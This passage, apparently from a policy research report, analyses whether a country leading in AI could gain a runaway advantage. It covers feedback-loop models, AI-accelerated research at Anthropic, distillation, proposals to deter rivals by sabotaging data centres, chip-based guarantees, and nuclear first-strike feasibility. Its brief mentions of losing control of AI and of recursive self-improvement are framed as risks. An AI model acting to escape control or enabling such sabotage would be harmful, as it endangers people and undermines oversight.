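| β | How much wider use improves the leader's AI, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
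| μ | How much of an income gap turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A value of −0.14 for λx, for example, means that copying alone would halve a technology gap in about five years.

When hardware is plentiful, and once any head start has faded, the technology gap changes each year by λx·*X* + β·*Z*, and the deployment gap by ρ·*X* + λz·*Z*. Suppose both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if the other did not exist. Learning from use exactly cancels copying when *Z* is −λx/β times as large as *X*. At that point the deployment gap will still widen if ρ·*X* is larger than −λz·*Z*. Substituting for *Z* gives Sytsma's condition for a lead that grows without limit:

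βρ > λxλz

In what Sytsma calls a "development flywheel," better AI leads to wider use, which leads to better AI, and this loop adds to the lead faster than copying and saturation reduce it. The flywheel doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and rivals may be copying the technology the whole time.

When hardware is scarce, a country can use only as much AI as it has machines to run. The leader then learns from *H* instead of *Z*, and it enlarges *H* by spending part of its extra income on chips and data centres. If capital moves quickly, the income gap is *X* + *H*, so the hardware gap changes by μ·*X* + (λh + μ)·*H*. The same reasoning gives

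βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Under this condition, a shortage of chips protects the leader rather than holding it back until others catch up, because the follower is too poor to build the chips it lacks.

If λx is positive, the technology gap widens even without either loop. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. He illustrates the possibilities with four scenarios, using numbers chosen as examples, not forecasts.

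| Scenario | λx, λz, λh | Hardware plentiful: βρ and λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | It fades |
| Stable gap | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | It grows only if hardware is plentiful |
| Development flywheel | −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | It grows |
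| Intelligence explosion | 0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | It grows |

In the "stable gap" scenario, only the shortage of hardware prevents a runaway lead. The gap would take about 32 years to halve, so it hardly seems to close over the 20 years of the simulation. In the flywheel scenario, copying is faster, but learning from use is more than four times as strong, so the leader still gains a runaway lead. Whether scarce chips restrain a leader therefore depends on how much the leader learns from using AI and how much of its income it reinvests.

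### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the first of these tables. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. Depending on the head start and on how fast capital moved, between 20 and 24 percent of runs were of the kind in which the gap closes. Between 39 and 62 percent ended with the leader at least 100 times richer than the follower. A country that started out as rich as its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become 100 times richer in 20 years.

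In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. These cases technically count as decisive, but a follower would have had plenty of time to respond. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but made almost no difference to how often the lead grew at all.

Self-improving technology, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Those runs took about ten years on average. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the other cases. The development flywheel accounted for only two, because a leader that deploys AI widely soon runs short of hardware.

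These percentages are not probabilities. The simulation drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had self-improving technology by assumption. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5 percent) of the 1,500 or so others. A 10 percent chance that self-improvement is real would therefore imply about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap, a 50 percent chance would imply about 42 percent, and a 90 percent chance about 70 percent. Even these numbers depend on the other ranges, including those for β and ρ, for which Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent.

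The upper limit for λx also depends on an assumption about copying. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, doubling in efficiency every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this four times faster, which adds 4.2. He counts half of that increase toward the quality of AI and assumes that a quarter of the result survives as a lead after rivals copy the rest, which leaves about 0.5. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The model can be used to work out what follows if rivals copy slowly, but not to predict how slowly they will copy.

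The model also assumes that copying does not close a large gap proportionally faster than a small one. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up proportionally faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would eventually level off at some very large size. The model leaves out alliances, trade in goods, and the chance that a country loses control of its AI.

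Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times richer. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to that point, and let the follower act. The strongest policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and limits how fast it can turn income into hardware. It prevented 11.5 percent of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-improving technology and 93 percent of those that did not. A milder policy, which uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented less than 1 percent of the gaps with self-improving technology and 19 percent of those without it.

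Denying hardware to the leader acts on the effects of a technology gap, so it can break a loop that runs through hardware but cannot stop AI that improves itself. Even in the self-improving cases, though, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower began early enough. The 93 percent figure rests on only about 80 runs, and it describes a follower denying hardware to a leader, whereas American export controls deny the leader's hardware to followers. A follower could do the same to a leader only if it controlled something the leader's industry could not do without.

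### How far behind the followers are

Sytsma recommends watching how strong these loops are rather than who has the best model. Nobody publishes estimates of β or λx, but several people track how long followers take to match the leaders' models. Most of them study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through the maker's service, are American.

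Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. On its combined index of model abilities, the gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier calculated an average lag of three months.

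Over a longer period, open models' lag has shrunk. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the lag, DeepSeek's V3 model was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, while leading open models in 2026 trailed by about two to three and a half months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The best closed model scored 58, and three other leading American models scored 53.

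Public tests may understate how far the followers lag, since companies can tune their models to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Both comparisons also leave out unreleased models that the leading companies use internally. The true lag of the best Chinese laboratories behind the best American ones could therefore be much longer than three months.

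A country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows, as happened between countries A and B. The figures since 2024 are what one would expect if copying had kept up so far, but they are weaker evidence about a period in which AI did most of the research.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

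According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the ratios may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

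Sytsma's λx is positive only if the leader's advantage over its rivals widens because of the size of that advantage. An acceleration of this kind does not yet meet that condition, since AI that speeds up research at every company could leave the gaps between them unchanged. But it makes a widening gap easier to imagine, particularly if the leader keeps its best models to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he grants that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

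Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lead in AI was growing or being copied. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the removals covered "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Davidson's argument depends on this kind of effort to block copying, though here a company made it, not a government. The removals would also leave a rival without the best evidence of how far behind it was.

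Anthropic sets thresholds at which faster research should trigger more safety measures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

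Research can double in speed while people still do some of it. METR looked at progress on well-specified tasks, and a laboratory can move much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the ideas. The speedup is limited because the human share still takes as long as before. If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times faster. An intelligence explosion of the kind Kokotajlo describes would need AI to do that last tenth too.

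### Chips and distillation

Sytsma's condition for scarce hardware matters most when a leader wants more chips and data centres than it can quickly build. By his figures, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, so hardware supply could easily fall behind demand if AI use spread fast.

If hardware is scarce and technology does not improve itself, a lead can run away only with heavy reinvestment. If the technology and hardware gaps each shrink by 15 percent a year on their own, β would have to be above 7 at a μ of 0.003, which Sytsma matches to spending 0.3 percent of national income a year on AI infrastructure. That is far above his range for β. At 2 percent of income, β would have to be nearly 1, and at 5 percent, 0.3. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, a few tenths of a percent of world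 output. He also cites Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI investment would rise towards $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be a few percent of output for a large economy. At that level, a β within Sytsma's range could be enough.

Chips are harder to copy than ideas, because a rival that knows how a chip works still needs a factory that can make it. A finished model is much easier to learn from. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so the new model can gain abilities without the developer repeating the research behind them. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

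OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Davidson lists distillation among the reasons a leader would struggle to keep its technology to itself, since a company that sells access to its AI also sells outputs that rivals can train on.

How long a lead would last depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are only a few months behind, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting who can use their best models. If it is one reason among many, a restriction would do much less, because Chinese researchers could still learn from published papers, products on sale and their own discoveries.

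Restricting access would also hurt the leader. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and revenue from customers pays for further investment. In Sytsma's terms, customers supply both β and μ. A company that kept its best model secret would stop rivals from training on the model's answers, but it would also lose users and income that help keep it ahead. It could do without them only if AI had become so good at research that the company no longer needed either.

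## Whether rivals would combine or strike in time

If rivals could not keep pace by copying, they would have to stop a leader in AI by combining against it or interfering with its work. Qin's rivals formed several coalitions, but they recognised the danger late, fought one another, let Qin bribe their officials and made separate deals with it. Rivals of a leader in AI might not repeat all of these mistakes.

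### How the rivals' position differs from that of Qin's

Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, China had 15 percent, and everyone else had 10 percent. If every other country had pooled its machines with China's, the coalition would still have had only a third of the American total. An alliance would matter more if it included countries whose factories the United States needs, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, but both have close ties to the United States.

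So China has to balance mainly by building up its own strength, and it cannot leave that job to another country. Quarrels among the weaker states would do less harm than they did in ancient China, because China's own effort does not depend on those states. But if China misjudged the danger or accepted a bad deal, no other country could take its place.

Sabotage would also take fewer states than a war against Qin, which needed a coalition with several armies. One capable government might be able to disable a data centre. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 10 to each threatened state, and the state that does it loses 4. If six states could each do it alone, each would be tempted to wait for another. If each acts with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody acts. With two such states the chance is 16 percent. A single capable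 state would act unless it expected to lose more than 10, for example because of a serious risk of nuclear war.

Late recognition is a greater danger, because companies publish only some of their progress. Segal writes that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough in California could surprise even Washington. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their peers have got and recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

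Rivals could also see a threat where there is none. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that interprets every commercial advance this way might raise so many alarms that its own officials start to ignore them.

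Qin bribed officials, but a leader in AI could offer whole governments access to its models and chips, and later withdraw it. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. An ally that relied on those companies would hesitate to join a coalition against their home country. But the United States has also helped its main rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

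Qin made peace with one state while it attacked another, and separate deals could recur in a different form. Today the most important deal would be between Washington and Beijing, and other countries might have to live with whatever the two agreed. China could also harm itself by giving up its present ability to obstruct the United States in return for promises about the future.

### The proposal to deter a bid for dominance by sabotage

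Some writers think the threat of sabotage could preserve the balance without an alliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state cannot safely ignore a rival's rush to superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the other states. Threatened states will therefore try to disable the rival's project, and a state that knows this has less reason to start one.

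Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps that a threatened state could take:

1. It spies on the rival's AI developers.
2. It sabotages a project covertly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply by hacking.
4. It attacks them physically.
5. It widens the conflict, for example by threatening things unrelated to AI.

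They think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by burying its data centres, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

The threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell a project aimed at dominance from a data centre that runs consumer services. Otherwise, it may attack the wrong one. Each side must also know that its rival is prepared to sabotage such a project, and must recognise a limited attack as limited so that it does not respond as though a general war had begun.

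Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that states discuss the escalation ladder in advance, place large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

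### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Researchers at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. Going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If a successful attacker inflicts a further loss of 10, that threshold falls to 45 percent. The threat therefore deters much better if it includes the wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder, but those are also the steps most likely to lead to nuclear war.

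Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because it makes the riskiest kinds of development less attractive and forces the state to divert money from research to protection. A state that fortifies its project and refuses all inspection also reveals its intentions, which gives its rivals a better reason to act.

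A threatened state might be too frightened to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that deterrence can work without precise limits, since nobody has shut down the American power grid to test it. But the example also counts against them, because a vague threat that protects the power grid could protect American data centres too.

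Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable trigger, clear warning, and an obvious culprit. They think AI lacks four of these features and may lack the other three. They especially worry that AI advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Qin's rivals faced the same difficulty when Qin took their land one piece at a time.

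Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard. It relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, but a state would sabotage an AI project before the project could do harm, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The target also does not need to know who sabotaged it. This is a fair reply about retaliation, but a target that blames the wrong country could still start a war.

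They also propose a trigger: fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems build the next generation on their own. But AI is already speeding up research while people still do some of it, so human involvement may disappear gradually. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the final stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if it proved too short. Timing matters because RAND's simulations suggest that strong measures against a self-improving leader usually fail once it is far ahead.

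Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right about the danger, but this does not show that threatening sabotage would make the race safer. A state that expects to be sabotaged has a stronger reason to hide its work, and that secrecy would make a mistaken attack more likely.

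Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. Researchers will find more efficient methods and learn to spread training across many sites, so training will eventually not need a large, conspicuous data centre. Leading companies may also use their own AI to find and repair weaknesses in their security. If hacking then stopped working, rivals could attack only with missiles.

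Theft is a less dangerous option because it destroys nothing and gives the leader less reason to retaliate. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal says that stealing a finished model could also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes the leader threatening. But theft would also make the world's most capable AI available to more governments, without reducing the danger of losing control of it.

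Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as an effort to preserve the balance of power, while the RAND critics call the threat unilateral and coercive. Both descriptions can be true. Sabotage is a form of balancing because it checks a stronger state, but it does so by weakening the leader rather than strengthening anyone else.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The leader could instead try to make rivals less afraid of it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might convince others that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint, and it is meant to keep a frightened rival from starting a war.

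A rival's fear depends on whether it thinks such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it against the rival. If a rival puts the chances at 50, 60 and 30 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees an overall danger of 9 percent. If American assurances reduce the last figure to 10 percent, the danger falls to 3 percent. So the United States might be able to prevent an attack without removing all doubt. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would not be enough if a rival were already sure of all three.

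Promises are easy to make, so a state that planned to dominate would make them too. Spending money to prove good intentions does not solve this problem, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war and would spend the money just as readily. Qin shows the danger of trusting such promises. In the mid-fourth century BC, its rivals believed it when it said that it only wanted its old place among the great powers.

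A government that broke a public commitment could damage its reputation, but a state that dominated the world would have little need of a good one. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge, or their aims, may change once they hold so much power, so even a rival that fully trusted the present government could worry about the next one.

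They consider it more promising for the leader to hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and a country able to overwhelm its rivals might also be able to take the chips back.

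Patell and Guest's other measures are more modest. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could demand a greater say before a first strike. The details would matter, since one past bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and so might not have covered a quick attack by machines. Some measures could also alarm rivals, because new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were on the way.

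In principle, the United States could build AI that was unable to help subdue other countries, or that always refused to. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret system without the restriction, and that AI doing general scientific research had not produced weapons anyway.

Researchers at RAND have proposed other alternatives to threats of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever its rivals develop, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In balance-of-power theory, preparing to withstand a rival's weapons is internal balancing.

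### Guarantees built into chips

Rivals might trust hardware more than each other's promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done and enforce rules about what it will do. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

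States could use the chips to support two guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any state from getting too far ahead. For example, the chips could limit how much computing power goes into training a model, or each bloc could be able to switch off much of the others' AI computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive version of MAIM. They do not expect states to use it often, but it would give a country falling behind the leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

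A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but forbids it to threaten the others, for instance by developing weapons that would defeat their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer such a guarantee because it would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. But it is much harder to verify, since unforeseen research could also produce a dangerous weapon.

A follower that accepted a sovereignty guarantee early might also be making a bad bargain. Years later, the leader could be vastly richer and have invented weapons that the agreement didn't cover, and the follower would have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that followers might demand a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage. The states that ceded land to Qin in return for peace instead gave up some of their leverage.

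States that distrust one another would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would stop working if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could test a random sample of finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. They would also have to look for older chips without the processor and for hidden data centres.

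### When a pause would be in a state's own interest

The measures so far are meant to change what rivals can do or believe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would choose to pause without being forced to. In their model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be terrible for both.

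Four variables decide the outcome:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and 0 means that the two states are equal.
- *W* is the value of winning instead of losing. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, compared with a safe win that is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed makes less difference to who wins.

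Let *q* be the chance that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice, *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause as well when

*C* > *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

If the rival races, the state still does better to pause when

*C* > *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

The second threshold is much higher, because a state that pauses while its rival races is likely to lose. The table shows both thresholds for two equal states.

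| Assumptions | A pause is best if the rival pauses | A pause is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

On the assumptions in the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever each expects the other to do, which they call Safe Harmony. Values in between produce the Trust world, where each state would pause if it believed the other would, but both race if they doubt it. Diplomacy and inspections can make the most difference in this middle range.

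The fourth world, called Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. With Δ at 0.2 and the first row's assumptions, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses out of caution, while the follower races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause. A large lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause, but the follower will pause only if it fears losing control much more.

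The thresholds are low enough that a government that took the risk of human extinction seriously would probably exceed them, but both rivals would have to believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert warnings and new safety institutes as signs that concern is rising, though they acknowledge that governments also respond to elections and other domestic pressures.

In the model, two states that both pause still compete, and one of them eventually wins safely, so a "pause" is closer to a slow, careful race. A real moratorium would produce no winner, so a state that expected to win might value it less than the model's pause. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which a country that was falling behind might choose instead.

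Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium would be more stable if states were less certain which of them was ahead, while Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to see more of the other's work. Both could be right if inspectors reported whether a state was breaking the rules but not how good its AI was.

### How states are responding in 2026

States have so far done little that resembles a coalition against a leader in AI, and most of their actions fit more than one category. Bargaining here means seeking an agreement that limits or shares an advantage, without taking either side.

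| Policy | Closest label | Why the label is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| China builds its own AI industry under party direction and passes civilian technology to its army | Internal balancing | It might do the same for economic growth alone |
| China seeks a leading role in international AI regulation | Bargaining | Rules that slow the leader would also help China catch up |
| The European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea try to control more of their own AI supply | Internal balancing | They want to depend less on both leading powers, and many still rely on American companies |
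| Countries use American models and chips | Bandwagoning | They may simply be buying the best product |
| Countries neither build advanced AI nor press for limits | Buck-passing | They may lack the means, or see no threat |
| The United States lets some advanced chips go to China | Bargaining | Sales also earn money for American companies |

China is the hardest case to judge. According to Segal, over the past decade it has developed a plan to pass technologies with civilian uses, such as AI, to its army more quickly. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government is racing. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created nearly all of the story that China is racing for lasting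 dominance. If he is right, China is balancing against American power in general and may not yet be responding to superintelligence.

The smaller AI powers hope to specialise in something the leaders need, such as energy, data centres, chips or talent. Segal doubts this will make them independent. But a group of them might have some influence if it controlled a part of the supply chain that the leader could not replace. That possibility gives them a better reason to cooperate than their small share of the world's computing power does.

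Governments have negotiated over AI safety more readily than over power. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes. These agreements dealt with accidents and misuse and did not limit how far ahead any country could get.

Slower development would affect the balance more directly. Roussel and colleagues describe a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public supported it. Calls for a slowdown grew louder in September 2026, but President Trump played them down. Rendall and colleagues note that his administration cites the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. In the model's terms,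 the administration acts as though it were in the Preemption world, but it would act the same way in the Trust world if it expected China to race.

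## Whether a lead in AI could be turned into control over armed rivals

Qin gained from each conquest because it could tax and conscript the people it conquered, and the losers could not punish it afterwards. A state could lead in AI, with rivals that had neither copied its technology nor stopped it in time, and still face an opponent that could destroy its cities even after losing every battle. To dominate such an opponent, the leader would have to disarm it or make it obey without a war. To govern it as Qin governed Zhao, the leader would also need a substitute for Qin's soldiers and officials.

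### What a nuclear-armed rival could still do

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. The size of its arsenal matters less than how much of it an enemy cannot find or reach. The United States divides its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

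In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger state can demand. When both sides can retaliate, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war tends to get its way, and a government will run enormous risks to keep its territory or its hold on power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Moscow on matters that Russian leaders care about deeply.

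Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways AI might remove this limit. The leader could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that warn the rival's leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation.

To carry out a splendid first strike, an attacker has to locate almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide without hearing each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that human analysts would miss. It might also search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than people can.

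Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each truck. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have a 60 percent chance of destroying every submarine, a 37 percent chance of destroying every truck, and a 22 percent chance of destroying them all. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The outcomes would not really be independent, because one breakthrough might expose every submarine and one good decoy might fool every search. The attacker would mostly be betting that its whole method worked, which it could not test in advance.

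The rival can also make the search harder without good AI. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, drive the real ones faster or play recordings of submarines underwater. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that even a truck that has been found may move before a weapon arrives. He also thinks watching the oceans closely enough would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

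Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit missiles that may come from any direction, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they waste. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival whose missiles were blocked might still send a nuclear weapon by sea.

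### The argument that AI could disarm a rival anyway

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists what an attacker must do to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent: keep the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, trucks and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that each task is physically possible but that doing all of them on the necessary scale has always cost too much.

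Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will go broke before the attacker does. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, defending becomes cheaper than attacking. Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that the leader could then afford dense networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in orbit.

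His evidence supports a smaller saving than that. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales about 21 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent as well. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, because the price of components also partly covers research, administration and sales. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

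Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only some of them are near a launch site at any time. If one in ten were in position, the defender would need ten interceptors for each missile, and at $100,000 apiece these would cost as much as the missile. If the rival added cheap decoys, defence would cost more than attack.

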